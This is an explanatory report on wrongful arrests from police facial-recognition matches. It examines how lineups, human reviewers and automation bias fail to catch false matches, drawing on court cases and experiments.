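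To report how many crimes its searches have solved, a department has to decide what counts as solved. If it counted arrests, it would have wrongly counted Dillon's case as solved for 59 days and Lipps's for more than five months. Guilty pleas are better evidence, but a defendant may plead guilty to get out of jail. The convincing cases are those where police found evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face, such as stolen goods in his home or his fingerprints at the scene.

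Craig, the former Detroit police chief, once said that if his officers used the software by itself to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". This was a rough estimate, not a measurement, and current algorithms are better. It still implies that detectives have to eliminate most of the names a search produces.

Police also argue that the officers who misused the tool are at fault in these cases, and the Lipps case partly supports them. Police in West Fargo and Fargo had the same name from the same search. West Fargo's police decided that it was not enough to charge anyone, while a Fargo detective obtained a warrant. That difference did not come from the software, and better software would not remove it. Fargo had left the decision to its detectives, without a policy or training to guide them.

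## Does a witness's choice from a photo lineup confirm the match?

Before asking for warrants against Robert Williams and Robert Dillon, police put each man's photograph in a lineup, and both times the person who looked at it picked him. An American photo lineup usually has six pictures, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people police know to be innocent. Police treat a choice of the suspect as corroboration because a witness saw the culprit, whereas the software only compared pictures. American courts accept that a reliable eyewitness identification can establish probable cause, so a detective with a match and a witness seems to have enough for an arrest.

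A facial-recognition match and a witness's choice can both be wrong for the same reason. A face search returns people who resemble the culprit. If the match is wrong, the lineup contains an innocent suspect who looks like the culprit, and the witness may choose him because of that resemblance.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts a false facial-recognition match with a false fingerprint match. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, and the false match did not make Mayfield any more likely to look like him. If a witness who had seen Daoud had then picked Mayfield from a lineup, that choice would have been evidence separate from the fingerprint match.

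Adding witnesses doesn't remove the problem, because they all see the same resemblance. Fitzgerald cites the case of Thomas Haynesworth. One crime victim wrongly identified him in the street, and four more victims then picked him from police lineups.

### Porcha Woodruff and the 2015 mug shot

On 29 January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that a gunman had taken his car. Earlier that day he had given a lift to a woman he didn't know, who appeared to be the gunman's accomplice. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. Police ran a still through facial recognition and got 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An examiner narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it,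 but the judge found no evidence of how the examiner had made it. The still was not in high definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

The victim picked Woodruff from six photographs on 3 February, the day after the search. He said he had seen the woman "in person for multiple hours". He had also told police he drank liquor with her, passed out and might have been drugged.

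The lineup photograph of Woodruff was a mug shot from 2015. Argueta and colleagues describe it as an old driving-licence photograph, but the court identifies it as a mug shot and says the search had returned a different picture. The lineup still depended on the match, because both pictures showed the face that had led police to Woodruff. Even a more recent portrait would not have shown that she was eight months pregnant.

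A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. When officers brought Woodruff in on 16 February, the investigating officer saw immediately that she was not the woman in the footage, who was not visibly pregnant and did not have the rose tattoo that Woodruff has on her arm. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges against her remained in place until 7 March.

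Woodruff sued the officer and lost in August 2025. The ACLU, which was not a party to the case, had argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that the false match tainted the lineup. Woodruff chose not to adopt that argument, so the judge did not rule on it, though she called the ACLU's points about the technology compelling. Woodruff's lawyer told reporters he planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025).

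James White, Detroit's police chief at the time, acknowledged that going straight from a facial-recognition search to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect". The ACLU notes that witnesses picked the false match in all three wrongful arrests then known in Detroit, those of Woodruff, Williams and Michael Oliver. These cases do not show how often witnesses make this mistake, because when a witness rejects a false match, police may never make an arrest, and the case would not be counted.

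### The Notre Dame experiment

In an experiment published in July 2026, Argueta and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, tested whether a larger gallery makes the mistake more likely. They chose eight men from a collection of police booking photographs as mock culprits. For each man, they used a face-recognition program to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images that included no pictures of him. The highest-scoring stranger from each gallery became the innocent suspect in a lineup. The lineups for each culprit all used the same five fillers.

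The 104 participants, all students, viewed 622 lineups in total. Each student learned the culprit's face by holding one photograph of him and sorting eight others into two piles, four of the culprit and four of other men. Students couldn't continue until they had sorted the photographs correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs one at a time and answered yes or no to each. They could change their answers but couldn't look at a photograph again.

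| Person in the suspect's place | Students chose him | Students chose a filler | Students chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, students chose somebody in 62.5 per cent of lineups. An even spread of those choices over the six photographs would have given each about 10 per cent. The lookalike received twice that, while the average filler received 8.5 per cent. With the two smaller galleries, an even spread would have given each photograph about 7 per cent, and students chose the lookalikes only slightly more often than the average filler.

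The program's similarity scores may explain this. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the average lookalike's score against the culprit's probe image rose from 0.18 with the smallest gallery to 0.25 with the middle one and 0.41 with the largest, but the lookalikes did not become more similar to the fillers.

The lineup still gave some protection. Even with the largest gallery, students did not confirm the false match about four times out of five, either rejecting all six pictures or choosing a filler. A detective who accepted that result would have had a reason to drop the lead.

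### How far the result can be trusted

The figure of 20.2 per cent comes from only 21 choices in 104 lineups. Those lineups used six of the eight culprits, with one lookalike each, so one unusually close resemblance could account for much of the increase. Each student also contributed six lineups, so the evidence is weaker than 622 separate witnesses would have given. All the faces belonged to Black men, and nobody has repeated the experiment with women or other groups.

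The choice of fillers also complicates the comparison. They were the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-image gallery, which would put them at roughly 100th to 120th in a gallery of 24,000. A bigger gallery therefore widened the gap between the lookalike and the fillers in their resemblance to the culprit. The experiment can't show how much of the increase would have remained if the fillers had been closer to the culprit too. This matters less for its relevance to police work, because detectives who take fillers from ordinary files probably create the same gap.

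The students had studied several clear photographs minutes earlier, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed a frightened or angry face once, weeks before. But the students may also have been more willing to guess, because they knew nobody would go to jail as a result.

The paper also claims that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but its evidence for this is weaker. Students who chose someone rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. The difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant, but the difference between the largest and smallest was not. The averages also include students who chose fillers, so they do not measure confidence in the lookalike alone.

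Argueta and colleagues expect a stronger effect in real searches, which may cover tens of millions of images. That is plausible, but students chose the lookalike about as often when the search covered 5,000 images as when it covered 500, and no experiment has tested searches of more than 24,000.

### How much a witness's choice adds

The figures still allow a rough estimate of how much the choice is worth as evidence. Students chose the culprit in 54.9 per cent of the lineups that contained him, and chose the lookalike from the largest gallery in 20.2 per cent. A choice of the suspect was therefore about 2.7 times as likely if he was guilty as if he was a lookalike (54.9 ÷ 20.2). By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after the choice are:

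odds before the lineup × 2.7

If a search gives police a suspect with a 10 per cent chance of being the culprit, a witness's choice raises that chance to only about 23 per cent. In the earlier example of a gallery of 10 million, the top candidate could be the culprit in at most 45 per cent of searches. A witness's choice would raise that figure to about 69 per cent, so police who arrested everyone a witness picked would still be wrong nearly one time in three.

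A witness's choice is more informative when an innocent suspect would look less like the culprit. With the lookalikes from the smallest gallery, the ratio was 6.7 instead of 2.7, and a witness's choice would raise a 10 per cent chance that the suspect is the culprit to 43 per cent. These ratios show the pattern, but they combine answers from different groups of students and partly different culprits, so they are not estimates for real lineups.

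A facial-recognition match makes a witness more likely to choose the matched person from a lineup. A detective who learns of the match and then of the witness's choice may treat them as independent evidence, and so count the same resemblance twice.

In the Williams case, the security contractor who picked him from six photographs was comparing them with a still from the shop's camera, not with a memory of the thief. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), written for Williams's side by a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, says she also knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect. She took seven minutes to decide. In the studies Kovera reviews, the time that best separated quick, mostly accurate choices from slower, mostly inaccurate ones was never above 36 seconds. Her choice mainly repeated the comparison that the software and the state examiner had already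 made, using the same poor picture of the thief.

### Evidence before the lineup

In 2020 a panel of eyewitness researchers led by the psychologist Gary Wells recommended that police have evidence linking a person to the particular crime before putting that person in a lineup. The American Psychology-Law Society, which had selected the panel, adopted the panel's recommendations as policy. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal principles, similarly asks for a "substantial basis" before a lineup.

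This is because, as in the calculation above, some witnesses will pick an innocent suspect however carefully police run the lineup. Most choices of a suspect will be right if police show witnesses mostly guilty suspects, but many more will be wrong if they show every plausible candidate from a database. Kovera also cites research in which police officers overestimated the chance that a suspect was guilty when the evidence was weak.

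It is debatable whether a face match counts as evidence-based grounds. A high score on a sharp photograph can make someone a much stronger suspect than an anonymous tip would, but even a strong match is evidence only about appearance, which the lineup then tests again. Before holding a lineup, police need evidence that would be unlikely to point to an innocent lookalike, such as a phone that was near the scene. Indiana law and Detroit police rules now include such a requirement. Fitzgerald reports that a draft by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which sets guidance for face examiners, also advises against using eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a match.

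Before the lineup, phone data showing that the suspect was nearby might raise the chance of guilt from 10 to 50 per cent. A witness's choice, at the ratio of 2.7, would then raise it to 73 per cent. That may still be too low to justify an arrest on its own, and most of the increase would have come from the phone data.

This rule could leave police with no way to pursue some robberies, where the only useful evidence may be a video and a frightened victim. It would also prevent some correct identifications, since students picked the culprit more than half the time when he was in the lineup.

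### Could police fix the lineup instead?

Telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent reduces mistaken choices. Kovera describes an experiment in which someone posing as a vandal damaged equipment during a lecture. Witnesses then viewed a lineup that did not include him. When researchers implied that he was in it, 78 per cent picked someone, compared with 33 per cent after a neutral instruction. Kovera also recommends that the person running the lineup not know which picture shows the suspect. These measures reduce guessing and prompting, but they don't change how closely a lookalike resembles the culprit. The Notre Dame students heard instructions adapted from those of police in Portland, Oregon, and still chose the closest lookalike twice as often as they would have if their choices had been spread evenly.

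Choosing fillers who look more like the suspect addresses the resemblance more directly. The ACLU's brief cites a meta-analysis, a study combining the results of earlier experiments, in which witnesses were more likely to pick an innocent suspect when the fillers resembled him only moderately than when they resembled him closely. The brief goes too far in saying that manually selected fillers "necessarily" look less like the culprit than the person the software picked. With the two smaller Notre Dame galleries, students hardly distinguished between such fillers and the software's pick.

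Research on fillers is also mixed. Police Professional's *Counter-intuitive approach to line-ups improves eyewitness reliability* reports a study in which fillers with dissimilar faces helped witnesses find the culprit without making them more likely to pick an innocent suspect. That may hold when the innocent suspect doesn't especially resemble the culprit, but a face search tends to produce suspects who look like the culprit.

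Police could choose fillers who resemble the culprit in the probe image as closely as the suspect does. If all six faces were equally close and witnesses still chose somebody 62.5 per cent of the time, an innocent suspect's risk of being chosen would fall from about 20 to 10 per cent. But the similarity would also make a guilty suspect harder to recognise. Police could not simply use the other people on the candidate list, because fillers must be people they know to be innocent and one of those on the list might be the culprit. Detroit's rules prohibit using lookalikes or images from face searches as fillers.

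Police could prevent this kind of false confirmation by not holding lineups after a face match, but they would also lose the evidence from witnesses who reject the suspect. In the Notre Dame figures, students failed to pick the suspect in 45 per cent of lineups when he was guilty and in 80 per cent when he was the closest lookalike. A rejection is therefore modest evidence of innocence, though it is useful only if detectives treat it that way.

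Police can keep that benefit and lose little by looking for other evidence first, because a lineup can wait. But once a witness has seen the suspect's photograph, they can't later give a memory unaffected by it. Detroit police had another lead in the Woodruff case. On the day of the face search, they arrested a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The victim gave police the same name that day. Detectives could have searched for Trinidad among the man's Facebook friends before they showed the victim Woodruff's photograph.

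## How often do people catch the software's false matches?

Before police show a witness a lookalike, someone at the agency has usually compared him with the probe image and accepted the match. This is the human review that agencies promise. Psychologists have tested how well people compare photographs of strangers without knowing the software's answer, and the results show what a reviewer can contribute before that answer influences them.

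### Why strangers are hard to compare

People tend to think they are good with faces because they easily recognise the ones they know. Someone who has seen a friend in different light, at different ages and with different haircuts can pick him out of a blurred snapshot. But if a viewer has only one photograph of a stranger and the nose looks wider in a second, he can't tell whether the second shows another man or was taken from closer up.

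*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026) puts people's average accuracy on laboratory face-matching tests between 60 and 90 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Participants see both faces together, usually in good photographs and often with no time limit. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports that up to 20 per cent of answers are wrong even when lighting, pose and expression are similar. It also reports that during a long session or under time pressure, people get worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people.

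Professional experience doesn't necessarily make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. When comparing one photograph with another, they did no better than students.

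### What a candidate list does to the task

A search makes the comparison harder because the software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different. The best-known measurement is in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). The Australian Passport Office searches its files with each new application photograph to check whether the applicant already holds a passport under another name. The researchers ran real application photographs through the same software, against more than a million passport pictures, and showed participants each applicant with the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, these earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't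 there.

In a first experiment, 36 students answered correctly on 45.1 per cent of lists for adults, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0 per cent for children. In a second experiment, with a limit of 18 seconds per list, 48 untrained people got 47.6 per cent right and 24 passport staff got 48.1 per cent. The staff had worked at the office for eight years on average and checked about 60 such lists a day, but those with longer service were no more accurate.

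Anyone who had answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, better than either group. The participants did do better than random choice, which would have scored about 11 per cent. But they made errors about as often when the applicant was missing from the list as when the applicant was present, and each error on a list without the applicant meant picking a stranger. Earlier researchers had found an error rate of about 30 per cent with lists of ten faces that people had compiled from much smaller collections. White and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the years between the photographs. That can't explain the errors on lists without the applicant, which they attribute to the software's ability to find closer lookalikes among a million people.

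They suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of software and reviewer together, but this is only a rough guide because the result depends on how often the list includes the right face. In passport work it almost never does (they cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400), and people may be more likely to miss something they rarely see. A police search is probably closer to the experiment, since 45 searches in 100 found the culprit in the earlier example of a gallery of 10 million.

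The software in these experiments did not yet use deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind today's programs. Clothier and colleagues later compared lists from an older algorithm with lists from a newer one. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, examiners given the newer algorithm's lists were less likely to find the right person when he was there, and less likely to reject everyone when he wasn't. A better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often, so examiners and algorithm together may still find more culprits. But an agency that upgrades its software and keeps the same reviewers shouldn't expect them to catch the same share of the software's mistakes.

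Reviewers also make more mistakes with longer lists. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) reports tests of inexperienced reviewers and then experienced ones. According to Argueta and colleagues, in one experiment Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. With 100 images, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers picked more wrong people, found fewer right ones, took longer and felt less sure. Correct answers tended to come quickly. Reviewers who had searched the list without success often guessed, so a choice made after a long search deserves less trust. The Michigan examiner who chose Robert Williams had 243 images to look through.

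Italy's national system always gives police 50 candidates. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested 180 untrained people on copies of its screens. When the person they were looking for was absent, participants picked fewer strangers if the screen showed a grid of faces than if it showed four faces or one at a time. Many eyewitness studies have found the opposite, that showing one face at a time reduces mistaken choices. The participants first studied the target for five seconds and then had to open a side-by-side comparison themselves, so the test partly measured memory. Still, it suggests that an agency can't simply apply the rules for witness lineups when it designs a screen for reviewers.

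### The Homeland Security test

Edakoth and colleagues measured how the reviewer's success depends on the threshold, which none of the experiments above did. Their study used 801 untrained volunteers and four commercial algorithms. The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the main immigration agencies, funded it.

They started with 2,290 good frontal photographs of 2,087 people and had each algorithm compare them, which gave almost nine million pairs. They then found the score at which each algorithm would produce one false match in 1,000 comparisons between different people, and the scores for one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These four thresholds marked out three bands. Pairs in the loosest band passed the first threshold but not the second, and pairs in the strictest band passed the third but not the fourth.

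For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band and added three true matches, the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest band. Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on an iPad, using a seven-point scale from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit, and nobody told them what the algorithm had concluded. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

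Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the loosest band and 21 per cent in the strictest. They accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches. The software had given every true match in the test a higher score than every false one, so a suitable threshold would have separated them perfectly.

Either acceptance rate can mislead if it is read alone, because a reviewer who called every pair different would catch every false match and be useless. The researchers therefore also report sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well people tell true matches from false ones, whatever their general leaning towards "same" or "different":

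d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 67 per cent becomes 0.44 and 21 per cent becomes −0.80, so d′ in the strictest band is 0.44 + 0.80 = 1.24. In the loosest band it is 1.81. Someone who couldn't tell the pairs apart would have a d′ of zero. People's d′ on the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, a deliberately difficult standard test, is between 1.64 and 1.75, so the lookalikes that software finds at strict settings are harder to tell apart than the faces in that test.

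The formula also shows the trade-off a reviewer faces in deciding how readily to accept matches. At a sensitivity of 1.24, a reviewer who accepted 90 per cent of the true matches would also accept about 52 per cent of the false ones. Reducing the accepted false matches to 5 per cent would reduce the accepted true ones to about 34 per cent. A detective with no other leads has a reason to accept matches more readily, and an instruction to be careful would mostly lead him to accept fewer matches of both kinds, without making him better at telling faces apart.

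### Does a stricter threshold make things worse?

A strict threshold removes most false matches before anyone sees them. The table starts with a million comparisons between different people and applies the volunteers' acceptance rates to the false matches in each band. The middle acceptance rate is derived from the published sensitivity figures.

| Band | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accepted | False matches left after review | Sensitivity (d′) |
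|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 900 | 8.5% | about 77 | 1.81 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 90 | about 10% | about 9 | 1.70 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 9 | 21% | about 2 | 1.24 |

An agency with its threshold at one in 1,000 would send its reviewers the false matches from all three bands, and about 88 per million comparisons would get past them. With the threshold at one in 100,000, about two would. One more false match per million would score above the strictest band, where the study had no pairs to test. The stricter setting is clearly safer, but reviewers catch only about 79 per cent of the false matches in the strictest band, compared with 91 per cent in the loosest. An agency therefore can't assume that a check that worked well at one setting will work as well at another.

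Edakoth and colleagues found that the share of false matches that reviewers detected fell by about an eighth, while the share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. At one point they overstate the loss, writing that detection fell by more than half.

In the base-rate example, each search of 10 million faces returned an average of 0.45 true matches and 10 false ones. If reviewers accept 67 per cent of the true matches and 21 per cent of the false ones, about 0.30 true and 2.1 false matches remain per search. Review therefore raises the share of matches that are correct from about 4 per cent to about 13 per cent, but it also rejects a third of the culprits that the software had found.

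A reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that the match is right by 3.2 (67 ÷ 21). This is close to the 2.7 for a witness's choice in the Notre Dame experiment. An investigator can't multiply the two figures, though, because the reviewer and the witness respond to the same resemblance.

The threshold in the example is one in a million, so its false matches would score higher than any in the study. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on such matches, which would push the result below 13 per cent. They also expect the decline to extend to candidate lists, which they didn't test.

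### How solid are these figures?

There were 800 reviewers, but they judged few faces. Some pairs appeared for more than one algorithm, and the strictest band contained only nine different pairs of lookalikes. The true matches came from six pairs. One very close resemblance could therefore shift the results noticeably, even if more volunteers were tested on the same faces.

This problem is worse when comparing algorithms, because each algorithm contributed only three pairs to a band. In the strictest band, sensitivity ranged from 1.06 for algorithm C to 1.44 for algorithm D. Those values imply that volunteers accepted about 29 per cent of C's false matches and about 17 per cent of D's, although the two algorithms were similarly accurate. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well people can catch its errors. That is sensible advice,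 since an algorithm whose mistakes look obvious to a person is more useful to an agency that relies on human review. But three pairs are too few to rank products, and the researchers call for a larger sample.

Some features of the design made the volunteers look worse than they might be at work. The researchers picked the highest-scoring false matches in each band and the lowest-scoring true ones, so both were harder than average to judge. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different" and so accept fewer matches, both true and false. Other features made the task easier than police work, where probe images are rarely sharp, frontal and evenly lit. The gallery of 2,087 people also contained fewer close lookalikes than one of several million would.

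The lack of training is less of a limitation than it sounds, because many agencies don't require users of these systems to be trained in comparing faces, and few users are, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025).

### Who does better?

Specialists catch more false matches than other reviewers. White and colleagues gave their candidate lists to seven facial examiners from the passport office, who investigate suspected fraud and spend much of their day on detailed comparisons. The examiners got 69.1 per cent of the lists right, about 20 points more than their colleagues and the students. They missed the right person as often as everyone else but picked a wrong one less often, and that improvement matters most to an innocent person on a candidate list. They were still wrong on nearly a third of the lists, and the sample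 of seven examiners was small.

Jonathon Phillips of NIST led a larger comparison in 2018. It tested 57 facial examiners, 30 facial reviewers, 13 super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to match faces), 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) reports that students erred on more than 30 per cent of pairs on average, and the face professionals on less than 10 per cent. Nine of the 87 face professionals got the highest possible score, and the super-recognisers also did extremely well.

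This is much better than the examiners' result on candidate lists, but these pairs were hard because the photographs varied in lighting, expression and appearance, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers worked. Nobody had searched a large database for the strangers most like each person. On simulated searches, professional examiners average about 30 per cent errors, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception*, which adds that the images in those studies were better than most police probe images. The 30 per cent figure is the better guide to how often examiners make errors after a search.

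Accuracy varies more between individuals than between job titles. Among the Australian passport staff, scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. White and colleagues therefore recommend testing people before giving them the work, which costs little and doesn't depend on finding training that works. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) describes beSure, a suitable test for police. It uses wrong faces that an open-source algorithm would have matched to the target, so it selects people who don't make the same mistakes as that software.

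### Which training works?

Agencies mention training with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by around 6 per cent or not at all. White and colleagues found that some methods in professional guidelines had failed when researchers tested them. A certificate from a short course is therefore weak evidence that an officer can reject a lookalike.

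More specific methods have had some success. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate when told to concentrate on particular facial features. Trained examiners also compare faces part by part instead of relying on an overall impression, and they can use scars and marks that an algorithm may ignore. This takes time, which a reviewer with a long candidate list may not have. White and colleagues point to studies in which people improved after working in pairs or after learning which of their answers were wrong. Police reviewers seldom get that feedback, because in many searches nobody establishes whether the match was right.

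A cheaper option may be for an agency to have its one reviewer compare the faces again on another day before it passes on a name. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* finds that combining several decisions by the same person about the same faces improves performance.

### Combining a person's judgement with the machine's

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, studied what happens when a person and facial-recognition software judge the same pair of photographs separately and a computer averages their answers. The person rates on a scale how likely it is that both show the same person, and the computer converts the software's similarity score to that scale before averaging. If the software is nearly certain and the person strongly disagrees, the result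 falls in the middle.

The researchers reused answers from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, who had each judged 84 pairs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing one person is rated more strongly as "same" than a pair showing two people, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. They then repeated the analysis with the 20 pairs from 2018 and the 184 people who had judged them.

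| Average accuracy | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close enough to the machine's accuracy averaged with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging helped most when person and machine were about equally good, and the benefit shrank steadily as the gap widened. In the 84-pair test, people up to 0.092 less accurate than the machine could still improve the result, so someone who scored 0.855 alone was worth including. Beyond that gap, most people made the result worse. Almost a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the machine alone. In the 20-pair test, some people did so badly that including everyone pulled the average accuracy below the machine's.

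The best results come from a rule that uses the machine's answer alone whenever the reviewer is less accurate than the machine by more than a set cut-off. Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same answers they then used to measure the gain, so an agency applying it to new reviewers would probably gain less. The best cut-off was also twice as large in the 20-pair test, at 0.188. To use the rule, an agency would have to test each reviewer first and accept that some reviewers' answers shouldn't count. The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017, and a current one would make fewer errors on the same pairs, leaving people fewer to correct.

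People can improve overall accuracy without catching false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions* (2022) suggests that earlier gains from combining people and machines came mostly from people recognizing matches that the software had missed. A person can easily see that a mask or an injury has lowered the score for two photos of the same person, but has no such clue when two strangers look alike.

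Police review also works in a different order, since the software searches first and the reviewer sees only the faces it returns. He therefore cannot identify a culprit it left out. To average independent judgements, an agency would have to get the reviewer's rating of each face before he learned its rank or score, and keep that rating even when it differed from the software's.

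## How does seeing the software's answer change a person's judgement?

The volunteers in the Homeland Security test didn't know what the algorithm had concluded about the faces. A police reviewer knows at least that the software picked each face he is shown, and many systems also put a score or a rank beside it. Edakoth and colleagues warn that people who see the algorithm's output may catch fewer false matches than their volunteers did.

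The software's answer can influence a reviewer in three ways. It can change how alike the faces look to him. It can make him accept the match because he trusts the software more than his own judgement, even though the faces look no more alike to him than before. It can also lead him to search for details that fit the answer and explain away those that don't. An agency needs to know which of these is happening because a remedy for one may not work for another. Hiding the score until the reviewer has judged the faces prevents it from changing how alike they look to him, but he may still defer to the software once he learns the score. Telling him to look harder may only give him time to find more details that fit.

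### What happens when people are told that two faces match

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half showing one person and half showing two. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", and read that a computer or another human had made this decision. The labels carried no information, because every pair had one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the other half. The researchers analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, after excluding those who failed an easy check with celebrity faces.

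| Label on the pair | Volunteers accepted two different people as one | Volunteers recognised the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A police reviewer is in the position of a volunteer who sees only "same person" labels. Volunteers' checks were still useful with that label, but less useful than with no label. Without a label, volunteers accepted 70 per cent of correct matches and 19 per cent of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a match was right by 3.7. With the "same person" label, they accepted 72 per cent and 25 per cent, which multiplied the odds by 2.9. If a match had a 10 per cent chance of being right before review, acceptance would raise it to 29 per cent without the label and 24 per cent with it.

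The labels hardly affected people's sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones. It was 1.24 with "same person" labels, 1.38 with "different people" and 1.39 with none, and the margins of error overlapped. The labels did change how much resemblance people required before they called two faces the same. In the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the shift was about one step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain" that the pair showed one person. This analysis can't separate a change in how the faces looked to people from a greater willingness to agree with the label, because both would produce the same answers.

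### Do people learn to trust wrong answers?

Howard and colleagues' labels were right only half the time, and the volunteers never found out. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, by the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann, describes three experiments with labels that were mostly right, as real software's would be. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. In the first two, 60 per cent of the labels were correct, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent read "unresolved".

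In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. When a pair showed two different people, students answered correctly 69 per cent of the time if the label was correct and 61 per cent if it wrongly read "same". In the second, the researchers told students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, which is closer to what agencies tell reviewers. Accuracy on pairs of different people fell from 70 per cent with a correct label to 48 per cent with a wrong one, a larger drop than in the first experiment. With an "unresolved" label it was 69 per cent, so the false "same" accounted for nearly all of the drop.

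In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann removed all wrong labels from the first 140 pairs and told students after each of the first 70 whether their answer was right. When wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a false "same" label than with a correct one. The size of that drop is uncertain because each student saw only one such pair, giving 30 answers in total. Across all wrongly labelled pairs, these students did significantly worse than those who had tried to ignore the labels, but not significantly worse than those who had checked them.

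These students had some reason to go along with the labels. Someone who follows a usually reliable source will usually be right, and a reviewer who ignored good software would make more mistakes overall. But a reviewer's job is to catch the software's mistakes, and he will miss them if he habitually goes along with its answers.

### Deferring after the faces have gone

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) isolates deference better than the label studies do. Its 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each, and answered "same" or "different" after each pair disappeared. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which the researchers had truthfully described as 92.3 per cent accurate. Participants could change their answer but couldn't look at the faces again. The system's answer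 therefore couldn't make the faces look more alike, although participants may have remembered them differently.

The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. But on the six pairs where the system was wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 44 per cent after a two-second view, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. On these pairs, participants who had said they were guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had answered "definitely".

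Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with simulated facial-recognition systems. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), most participants improved when helped by a system that was more than 90 per cent accurate, but on average they remained far less accurate than the system alone. They missed its errors and overruled many of its correct answers, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was. People also tended to find the same pairs of faces difficult as the algorithm did, so a reviewer is likely to feel least sure when the software is wrong.

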